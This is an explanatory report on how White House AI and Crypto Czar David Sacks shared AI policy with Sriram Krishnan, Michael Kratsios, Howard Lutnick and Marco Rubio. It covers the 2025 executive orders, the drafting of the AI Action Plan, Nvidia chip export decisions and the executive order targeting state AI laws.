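# How David Sacks shared AI policy with Sriram Krishnan, Michael Kratsios and Cabinet officials

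## The posts and the people appointed to them, December 2024 to spring 2025

David Sacks, a San Francisco venture capitalist, was the White House "AI and Crypto Czar" from the start of Donald Trump's second term in January 2025 until March 2026. He advised the president on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. He ran no department and could not issue regulations or grant export licences himself, so his policies took effect only through officials who could.

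Four of these officials matter most for AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former technology executive, was senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios directed. Howard Lutnick, as Secretary of Commerce, headed the department that licenses most exports of AI products. Marco Rubio was Secretary of State and, from May 2025, also national security adviser. Signed orders, a Senate vote and Trump's own announcements show fairly clearly who held what power in the first months. Later disputes among these men became public mostly through unnamed sources.

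### Sacks, an adviser without a department

Trump announced Sacks's appointment on December 5, 2024. In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment* (Trump, 2024), he wrote that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in AI and cryptocurrency, work on a legal framework for the crypto industry and lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). He did not mention a staff, a budget or any power over agencies. Most of the rest describes Sacks's business career as chief operating officer of PayPal in its early years, founder of the software company Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and later founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-host of the *All-In* podcast. Sacks had also hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024.

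Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, expected the holder of the new post to act on crypto as a go-between for Trump, Congress and the financial regulators. They also reported that Sacks would be a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* said that because of this status he would face no confirmation hearing but would also lack the direct power of a formal office. It added that czars issue orders, while Sacks sounded more like an adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024) said he had "no legal authority".

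Even the post's title was informal. In the orders he signed in January 2025, Trump used "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", but a White House fact sheet on one of those orders, *Executive Order to Establish United States Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (2025), used "AI & Crypto Czar" for the same post.

Smith (2025), in *David Sacks' rules for success in Trump's Washington*, wrote that White House czars tend to be spokespeople rather than operators, but judged Sacks an exception. Smith had spoken to a dozen people who dealt with Sacks, most of whom he did not name. He thought Sacks had succeeded partly because he took the trouble to win over the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as well as Lutnick and other aides, whereas Elon Musk had relied on his direct link to Trump. The portrait is favourable and draws on people with reasons to stay on good terms with Sacks, but it fits his formal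 position. He had no legal authority to instruct Cabinet secretaries, so he had to persuade them.

### The 130-day limit

Congress created the category of special government employee so that agencies could hire experts who work mainly outside government. An agency may use it for someone it expects to serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The main benefit is that these employees face looser ethics laws. For example, a private firm may pay them for time spent on government work, which criminal law forbids for ordinary federal staff.

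Cusick (2007), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explained in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* how agencies apply the 130-day limit. The agency makes a good-faith estimate in advance, and that estimate fixes the person's status for the whole year, even if he ends up serving more than 130 days. An overrun matters only when the agency has to make a credible estimate for the following year. Part of a day counts as a full day, including on Sundays. Any day with paid government work also counts, however brief the work. Unpaid paperwork does not count, nor does a short email or fifteen minutes' reading at home.

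Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress doubted that Sacks had stayed within the 130-day limit. In a letter of September 17, 2025, released by Senator Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on May 29 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, and on July 25 if he had worked every business day. The letter also quotes Craft Ventures, which had said that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House, which had said that it counted only the days he worked as czar.

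That arithmetic works under Cusick's rules only if Sacks did very little official business on his California days, because an afternoon of calls about chip exports counts as a day wherever he makes them. The members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had taken meetings or answered emails for the White House while in Silicon Valley. They also asked for a list of the days he had served, which the White House had not made public. Smith had reported earlier that month that Sacks tracked his days very carefully and had some to spare. An unnamed White House colleague told Smith, "He has no intention of leaving," and Sacks stayed until the following March. Without the list, outsiders cannot check either account of his days.

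A working year has about 260 days, so if Sacks kept to the limit, he worked in government about half the time. Someone else had to handle AI policy on the other days.

Sacks's investments might have narrowed his role further. Special government employees remain subject to conflict-of-interest law, and Lai and Lowenkron had expected him to withdraw from matters that could affect his holdings. Citing an ethics memorandum, Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold AI-related stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). The White House gave him ethics waivers to cover what he kept. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in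 St. Louis, told the broadcaster that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis. The waivers let Sacks keep taking part in AI decisions that he might otherwise have had to leave to Kratsios and others.

### Kratsios and Krishnan at OSTP

Trump named the rest of the technology team on December 22, 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Announces OSTP, Tech, Crypto Policy Appointments*. He chose Kratsios as both director of OSTP and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a title usually shortened to science adviser. Only the directorship needs the Senate's approval, as McKenzie (2024) explained in *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D*. The January orders assign their tasks to the science adviser rather than to the director of OSTP, so Kratsios did not need to wait for a Senate vote before taking them up.

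The Senate confirmed Kratsios to lead OSTP on March 25, 2025, by 74 votes to 25 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025). All the Republicans, 20 Democrats and one independent voted for him, according to Zhang's *Senate Confirms Leaders for NIH and OSTP* (2025). In Trump's first term, he had been chief technology officer at OSTP and, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office* (2025), its de facto head. He then became acting under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon, and later a managing director at Scale AI. TechTarget's *Trump's tech policy appointments ready to unleash AI* credits him with most of the work on Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, so he had already done a version of Sacks's new job from inside the White House.

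OSTP is a permanent office that Congress established by statute in 1976, whereas the czar's post existed only because Trump had announced it. But OSTP coordinates other agencies and does not command them. Kratsios's confirmation hearing in February showed that limit. When senators asked him to commit to honouring existing agreements under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, he deferred to Lutnick, as Axios' *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025) noted.

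Trump named Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP in the same December 22 announcement. Krishnan had managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, and in 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for which he opened a London office, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Trump wrote, in a post quoted by TechTarget, that Krishnan would work "closely with David Sacks" and "help shape and coordinate AI policy across government". He described the whole group in similar terms, as a team "working in conjunction with" the czar, according to Indian Startup News' *Donald Trump picks Indian-origin Sriram Krishnan as the Senior Policy Advisor*.

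This left Krishnan with something like two superiors. He formally belonged to OSTP, which Kratsios headed, but Trump tied his daily work to Sacks, who had no formal place in that office's chain of command. The announcement does not make clear whose view would prevail if the two men disagreed. By September 2025 Smith was describing Krishnan as half of Sacks's "small team", responsible for AI, while Bo Hines had until recently led the work on crypto. This is a journalist's description, not an official one, but it suggests that Krishnan's tie to Sacks mattered more in practice than his formal position at OSTP. The arrangement gave Sacks a specialist inside an established office and left Kratsios with an adviser who took much of his agenda from someone else.

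*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) placed Sacks's post inside OSTP. Trump's January 2025 orders do not, and they list the Special Advisor separately from the science adviser.

### Lutnick's and Rubio's departments

Lutnick and Rubio held a different kind of power, because each ran a department with thousands of employees, money from Congress and duties set by law. Lutnick had previously run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. At Commerce he took over the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, the rules under which a company needs a government licence to send a technology abroad. His department also contained the AI Safety Institute, which tested AI models and which the department later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Kratsios's office, OSTP, invited comments on a national AI plan early in 2025, technology organisations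 asked for a stronger export bureau and for the institute to be kept, Zhang reported. Lutnick's department would have to carry out both requests.

Rubio, a former senator from Florida, was Secretary of State. The January orders do not mention that office, so at first he had no assigned part in AI policy. He gained one through his second post.

### The orders of January 23, 2025

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed three orders that gave Sacks's post of Special Advisor a formal role in government, with a different rank in each order.

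The weakest role was on PCAST. Trump had said in December that Sacks would lead the council, but Executive Order 14177, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), made him co-chair with the science adviser. The council has at most 24 members, who advise the president. All but a few come from outside the federal government and serve without pay. Agency heads must give the council information when the co-chairs request it, so far as the law permits, but they need not follow its advice.

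Sacks got his strongest position in crypto. Executive Order 14178, *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets, chaired by Sacks as Special Advisor. The other members were eleven officials or their deputies, including the Secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the heads of the two main market regulators, the science adviser and the national security adviser. Lutnick, as Commerce Secretary, and Kratsios, as science adviser, therefore sat in a group under Sacks. Agencies had 60 days to send him recommendations on which of their crypto rules to drop or change, and he could choose the group's executive director. But Trump put the group inside the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, and its report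 had to go to the president through his economic adviser. Sacks could shape the group's proposals, but the regulators kept the power to adopt them.

As Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, Sacks shared the work of planning AI policy with two other officials and did not chair it. In Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI action plan. They were to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and the heads of relevant agencies. Only the science adviser and the national security adviser were to decide which agencies were relevant. Sacks's exclusion may be an accident of drafting, because the next section has all three officials choose which agencies to consult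 in reviewing what the government had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Either way, Lutnick had no guaranteed part in the AI plan, although his department would have to carry out much of any policy on chips.

The review of Biden's measures divided the work in the same way. Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser were to identify actions that stood in the way of the new policy, and the agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind them "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The budget director was to rewrite the government's rules for its own use of AI in coordination with the science adviser, and Sacks had no assigned role. All three orders end with a standard clause that preserves the legal authority of departments and their heads. Sacks could tell Lutnick that a Commerce rule conflicted with the president's policy, but only Lutnick's department could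 change the rule.

Trump assigned these tasks to posts, not to named people, so they passed to whoever held the post. Mike Waltz was national security adviser in January. On May 1, 2025, weeks after the news that Waltz had added a journalist to a group chat about military plans, Trump nominated him as ambassador to the United Nations. *Trump names Secretary of State Rubio as acting national security adviser* (MPR News, 2025) reported that Rubio would take over the job while remaining Secretary of State. Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts before him, Fortune noted. The new job gave Rubio a seat on Sacks's digital assets group and a third of the responsibility for the AI plan. By then, 98 of the 180 days Trump had allowed for the plan had passed.

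## Writing the AI Action Plan, January to July 2025

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline in Trump's January order. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed it. Dean Ball, a policy adviser on Kratsios's staff at OSTP, appears to have written most of the text. OSTP also ran the public consultation and collected comments from the rest of the government. Sacks and Krishnan argued for the plan's ideas and promoted it, but there is much less evidence about their day-to-day work.

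### The public consultation

OSTP began asking for comments in early February, according to FedTech's *White House AI Action Plan* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OSTP made the request jointly with the National Science Foundation. The two agencies asked which policies would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. They received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

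Kratsios had not expected so many replies. A week after the plan's release, he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said he had wondered who would notice a request from an office few people had heard of (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). AI companies, large financial firms, civil society groups and Hollywood stars all replied.

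In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said he found a small number of the comments extremely useful, especially some specific proposals on power for data centres. The commenters included dairy farmers' groups. Ball wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he had too few recommendations he felt sure of.

Several organisations said afterwards that the plan had taken up their advice. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the AI company Anthropic said this about many of its recommendations, and a wholesalers' association said it about several of its own. The White House chose those quotations for publicity, and a match between a comment and the final text does not prove that the comment changed anything. CSET pointed to advice that the drafters had left out. Google and many others had stressed that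 the United States needs skilled immigrants to keep its lead in AI, but the plan does not mention immigration, a subject that divides Trump's supporters.

### Drafting at OSTP

Trump's order had assigned the plan to three officials without putting one in charge, but Ball told Statecraft that OSTP got the lead role within the administration's first few days. Ball did not yet work there, so he must have heard this from colleagues, but his account is consistent with OSTP running the consultation. Kratsios said at CSIS that he had worked on the order during the transition, when Trump's team debated whether to write another national AI strategy. They settled on an "action plan" because they wanted agencies to start work as soon as possible.

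Kratsios also recruited Ball, who had spent his career at think tanks and wrote a newsletter on AI. Shortly after the 2024 election, Ball published an article on what AI policy should be, and people joining the administration contacted him. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that Kratsios's offer came easily but that arranging the job took months. Congress gives OSTP a small budget, so the office borrows many of its staff from other agencies, universities and nonprofits. MeriTalk reported that Ball joined in mid-April.

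Ball said he "held the pen" for the vast majority of the process, which in government means keeping the master draft and deciding which of the other agencies' changes go into it. He cannot have meant the whole six months, because only about 100 days remained when he arrived. He told Statecraft that by late April, when he had been in the job for only about two weeks, the draft was already about 75% similar to the published version. He attributed this speed to having done most of the research before he joined. That is plausible, though colleagues may also have drafted some of the text before he came.

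Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to approve the draft, a step that officials call clearance. He did not want every agency to comment on the whole plan, because that would slow the work and make leaks more likely. He sent each agency only the groups of actions that concerned it, and described the result as 20 or perhaps 40 small negotiations running at once. An agency that appeared in one action in a group of five saw all five, and Commerce appeared so often that it saw nearly the whole plan. White House offices got the full draft about a month before release. The agencies got it at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to clear only their own parts. He also used AI models to simulate the agencies' objections in advance.

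This arrangement gave OSTP a good deal of influence over the plan. Ball put its staff at only 25 or 30 people, but when two agencies wanted different wording, the person drafting the plan decided. Lutnick's Commerce Department could object to almost anything in the draft but could not decide the final wording.

Most of the plan's text already existed by the time Rubio replaced Mike Waltz as national security adviser. In late May, Rubio reorganised the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. Much of its technology work passed to OSTP by default, and Ball said that anything vaguely related to AI came to him. Ball thought the change made OSTP more powerful within the White House but perhaps weaker in dealing with the departments. Cabinet secretaries find it hard to resist a united White House, and OSTP could no longer count on the NSC's support.

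### Rival claims to authorship

Fortune (2025) credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing the plan. The Milken Institute called Krishnan a "key architect" of it in a speaker biography. He helped to author it, according to the podcast notes for Conviction's *America's Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan*, and "largely developed" it, according to the introduction to Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Hosts tend to introduce guests generously, and Krishnan claimed less in the interview itself. He said that he was very proud of the plan and that Trump "gave us four to five months" to come up with it, but he did not describe writing any of it.

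When CSIS hosted Kratsios, the think tank's president, John Hamre, said that the plan would not have been possible without OSTP. Kratsios himself named only the three officials in Trump's order and did not mention Ball or Krishnan.

A profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to business, names Ball as the plan's primary author, as does *Who Is Dean Ball?* from the Indian news site Republic World. On the day of the plan's release, Ball credited his superiors, writing in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio had authored it. After leaving government that August, he told Statecraft, "I wrote the plan." These statements can both be true, since staff often draft documents that their superiors sign.

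Ball has the strongest claim to have drafted the plan because he described the drafting step by step, including the parts that went less well. But he and Krishnan each focused on their own colleagues. In the Statecraft interview, Ball mentioned Kratsios and Rubio but not Sacks or Krishnan, while Krishnan spoke repeatedly of Sacks and left out Kratsios and Ball. These omissions may not mean much, since Ball publicly thanked both Kratsios and Sacks when he resigned, according to MeriTalk.

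The rival claims also overlap because Krishnan's post was formally at OSTP. The Revolving Door Project lists him as involved in drafting the plan but doesn't say which parts. Krishnan says he and Sacks brought to the White House a belief in less red tape for AI companies and easier access to American technology for allies. Both ideas appear throughout the plan. Sacks probably didn't do much of the drafting himself, given his 130-day limit.

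### The three signatures

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Kratsios signed as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and Sacks as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Rubio signed as Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, the formal title of the national security adviser, rather than as Secretary of State.

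Lutnick did not sign the plan, and Trump's January order had not made him a co-lead, though people sometimes describe him as one. The confusion is understandable because Commerce received a large share of the tasks, and on the day of the plan's release Trump signed a separate order that put Lutnick in charge of a programme to promote AI exports.

The three signers stressed different things in their public statements. Rubio spoke mostly about competition between countries. In a White House release (2025), he called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" and said the plan would ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". Sacks said the country must also put American workers at the centre and "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". Kratsios's statement, quoted in Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, was mainly about organising the federal government's own efforts on innovation,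 infrastructure and global leadership.

The plan includes all of these themes but gives them different weight. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, which is close to Kratsios's summary. Rubio's theme belongs mostly to the third pillar. Sacks's two concerns match principles that the signers applied to the whole document, that AI should help workers and that AI systems should be free of ideological bias. A third principle, guarding against misuse and theft of the technology, got less public attention. Kratsios said at CSIS that the plan deals with the gravest risks of AI, but not "front and center".

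Sacks was most visible at the launch. Trump presented the plan at "Winning the AI Race", an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, according to Good Morning America. The vice president and five Cabinet secretaries also took part. Ball thought the launch mattered afterwards because it showed agencies that the president cared about the plan. In Ball's last weeks at OSTP, many more officials asked for the office's views.

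### How the plan divided the work

The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions, many with a lead agency. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, shows how the signers divided them. None of the actions is assigned to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the post Sacks held when he signed the plan.

The plan gave Commerce some of the most consequential work. The department was to set up a programme to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages, which combine chips, AI models and applications. Commerce would choose the winning groups, and the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other bodies would help it arrange the sales. Commerce was also to write new export controls on components of chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies already controlled the main machines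 but many of their parts were still uncontrolled.

The AI Action Plan also gave Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the lead in checking the most advanced models for national security risks. Until then, the center's survival had been in doubt. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kratsios at CSIS, said some people in Washington thought CAISI was the most important agency in the world and others wanted to abolish it immediately. Kratsios said CAISI's main job should be working out how to measure AI models reliably.

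The State Department was to lead a diplomatic plan for a global AI alliance, in coordination with Commerce, Defense and Energy. It was meant to persuade allies to adopt similar export controls, so that their companies would not sell China and other rivals what American companies could not sell them. State and Commerce were also to argue for American positions in the international bodies that set technical standards. But the Atlantic Council, a think tank, pointed out that layoffs at State that same month had closed the office responsible for countering China in those bodies. Rubio headed State and had also signed the Action Plan in his other post.

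OSTP's tasks were mostly consulting and planning. It was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back, then work with the agencies concerned, and to publish a new strategy for federal AI research. The wider effort to revise or repeal regulations went to the White House budget office.

One action in the plan called for Commerce, OSTP and the NSC to explore with industry whether advanced chips could report their location, so that the government could tell if smugglers had taken them to a country under export controls. This gave Lutnick, Kratsios and Rubio a shared task, but Sacks had no assigned part in it.

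The plan made recommendations rather than giving orders, and Ball called it a "should" document with no "shalls" in it. The drafters included only steps that agencies could take with their existing money and legal powers. Ball also said the administration generally left rules to the department responsible for them. On export controls, he described the attitude as "we're going to let Commerce do it."

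An agency could therefore ignore an action or let it stall. Ball said that OSTP should first try to resolve the problem with the agency, and that if this failed, someone would have to call the White House chief of staff. Sacks was well placed to make that call because, by Smith's account, he had won over the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

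## Chip exports and state AI laws, May 2025 to March 2026

Sacks's dependence on other officials was clearest in export controls. When a company applies for a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, Lutnick's Bureau of Industry and Security can grant or refuse the licence, attach conditions, or take months to decide. Sacks could argue for a sale inside the White House and negotiate one abroad, but companies could not legally export the chips until the bureau granted a licence. He met a similar limit later in 2025, when he tried to stop states from regulating AI.

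### Dropping the AI diffusion rule

Sacks and Commerce agreed on the first chip decision. Five days before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips the middle tier could buy. A company could get permission to build beyond those caps, but it had to keep 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using third countries to get chips they could not import directly. In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw it.

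On May 7, a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security called the AI diffusion rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Two days later, Sacks wrote on X that "the AI diffusion rule must go", as Klimasinska reported in *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says* (2025). The bureau took formal action on May 13, two days before companies had to start complying. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told its enforcement officials to stop applying the rule, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The same day, Sacks told an investment forum in Riyadh that the United States could manage the security risks without blocking the spread of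 its chips, Reuters reported.

In the stricter part of Kessler's announcement, the bureau warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting Chinese developers train AI models on American chips. It also advised exporters on how to keep smugglers out of their supply chains.

Commerce had promised a replacement rule, but Sacks may have wanted less regulation than the department did. He opposed rules that would have made it hard for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centres abroad, five people told The New York Times (*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, 2025). By late July the administration was considering not issuing a replacement, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*.

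Like Sacks, Krishnan wanted to give allies easier access to American technology, but reporters covering the individual chip decisions wrote mostly about Sacks. Rubio had been national security adviser for less than two weeks when Commerce dropped the rule, and his best-documented intervention on chips came in October.

### The Gulf agreements

With the diffusion rule gone, older Biden-era rules still required government approval for every chip sale to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explained. Lutnick's department therefore kept control of whatever Sacks negotiated there.

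In May 2025, around the time of Trump's tour of the Gulf, Sacks struck a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, most of them made by Nvidia, to the UAE, according to The New York Times. The number alarmed some White House officials, who feared China would get access to the technology. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that some Pentagon officials also doubted that G42, an Emirati AI company, would fully cut its ties with China.

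NSC staff wanted tighter limits on chip exports. Trump dismissed six of them, including David Feith, after a half-hour meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. Sacks took a central role in the negotiations after Feith's dismissal, according to The Decoder, which summarised a New York Times investigation.

The agreement then stalled for months, partly because officials worried that China might get access to the chips through G42, which was to receive about a fifth of them. Sacks urged his colleagues to settle the matter, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Raw Story's *Major Trump tech deal at risk of blowing up*.

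The other obstacle was Lutnick, who had supported the deal at first but then pressed the Emiratis to complete their promised investments in the United States before his department released the chips. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that this frustrated Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia's multibillion-dollar AI chip deal for UAE stalled for months, WSJ says*. The White House denied any rift. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, said Sacks and Lutnick were both "integral to the President's AI agenda", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. An Nvidia executive said the company had no concerns about how the deal was going.

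Commerce's decisions that autumn fit the account of a cautious department. Its first licences covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, with projects in the UAE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The department thus allowed some exports without deciding what to do about G42.

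Commerce let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the approvals to November 19. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security noted that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. Before the approvals, the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a crypto company started by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The timing alone does not show that the purchase influenced Commerce.

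### The AI exports order

Between the May agreement and the November licences, Trump gave the departments a standing programme for selling American AI abroad. He signed Executive Order 14320 at the launch of the AI Action Plan on July 23 and, according to The New York Times, handed Sacks the pen. But the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave Sacks's post no task.

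Trump gave most of the work to Lutnick, who had 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program in consultation with the Secretary of State and the director of OSTP. Lutnick was to invite groups of companies to propose the Action Plan's "full-stack" packages, which also had to include data storage and security measures. Each group had to name its target countries, explain who would own and run the data centres, and specify the federal help it wanted. Lutnick would choose the winners after consulting State, Defense, Energy and OSTP. Companies in the programme still had to comply with export controls and obtain any required licences.

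As Secretary of State, Rubio chaired the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body that was to coordinate federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance for the chosen packages. He was also responsible for a single government strategy to promote AI exports. Kratsios, as director of OSTP, had a smaller role. Lutnick had to consult him when setting up the programme and choosing proposals, and Kratsios could appoint a senior official to Rubio's group.

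### Nvidia's chips for China

Trump himself made the main decisions on China. The first concerned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China. The administration banned its export there in April 2025. Sacks argued in the White House that the ban helped China by sending customers to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, four people told The New York Times. In July, Sacks and Huang made their case to Trump in the Oval Office, and Trump approved the sales before the meeting ended.

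Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC, saying the aim was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). He also dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. His reasoning was close to Sacks's, but it implied a limit on which chips could be sold, since it depended on the H20 not being one of Nvidia's best.

The administration said it would grant the licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and cautioned local firms against buying it. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% in 2022 to virtually zero. The months after the approval therefore gave little evidence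 on whether Sacks was right that American sales would hold Huawei back.

Allowing sales of Blackwell chips to China would have been a much larger step. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that Trump wanted to discuss Huang's request to sell them shortly before meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30. Rubio and other senior officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also opposed approval, and Trump dropped the subject.

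This account of the advice comes from unnamed current and former officials. Trump confirmed to reporters only that he had not discussed approving Blackwell sales with Xi, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). If the account is right, Rubio won in October as Sacks had in July, by persuading the president, since neither man could grant or refuse a licence himself.

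By late November officials were discussing the H200, which is older than Blackwell but considerably more powerful than the H20. Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says*, 2025). On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Blackwell stayed off the Chinese market.

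### State AI laws

Sacks also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, known as preemption, so that AI companies would not face different rules in each state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. In November Republicans planned to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed a federal standard, FedScoop reported. Congress refused again before the end of the year.

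While the defence bill was still under negotiation, a draft executive order leaked. It would have threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal grants, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025). Mintz (2025) pointed out that the threat to withhold broadband money came from the failed Senate moratorium. The White House appeared to pause the order after the leak, but on December 8 Trump and Sacks both posted that it was coming, according to DLA Piper (2025). Trump signed it three days later, with Lutnick and Sacks beside him.

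A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told departments and regulators to use their existing powers and named the White House advisers they should consult. The tasks below come from Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Who acts | Task | Deadline | Advisers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | Sacks, Kratsios, the economic adviser and the White House counsel |
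| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to the task force | 90 days | The same four |
| Commerce Secretary | Set conditions on leftover broadband money for states with such laws | 90 days | None |
| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants | None | Sacks |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Sacks |
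| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | 90 days | Sacks |
| Sacks and Kratsios | Write a proposal for Congress to override conflicting state laws | None | None |

This order gave Sacks his strongest formal position in AI policy, with a role in every task except the broadband conditions, but mostly he had only a right to be consulted. The Attorney General decided which laws to challenge, and Lutnick decided which to list. Lutnick's list had to include laws that made AI models alter truthful answers or forced companies to make disclosures that might violate the Constitution. The broadband penalty applied only as far as federal law allowed, and only to money not meant for building networks.

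Sacks and Kratsios were jointly responsible for the proposal for Congress. Trump barred them from overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most matters concerning data centres, and on how state governments buy and use AI. Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* that the leaked draft did not include these exemptions. At the signing, Sacks promised not to challenge children's safety laws and said that states had more than 1,000 AI bills under way, a figure Hendrix called disputed. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that Trump was reviving a policy the Republican-led Congress had already rejected twice.

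The proposal came out as a legislative framework in March 2026, the same month Sacks left the czar's post. In the order, Trump had asked for a national standard that would also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The framework could not override any state law unless Congress passed it. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), there were still no national AI rules in June, and Congress was "frozen" on the subject ahead of the midterm elections.

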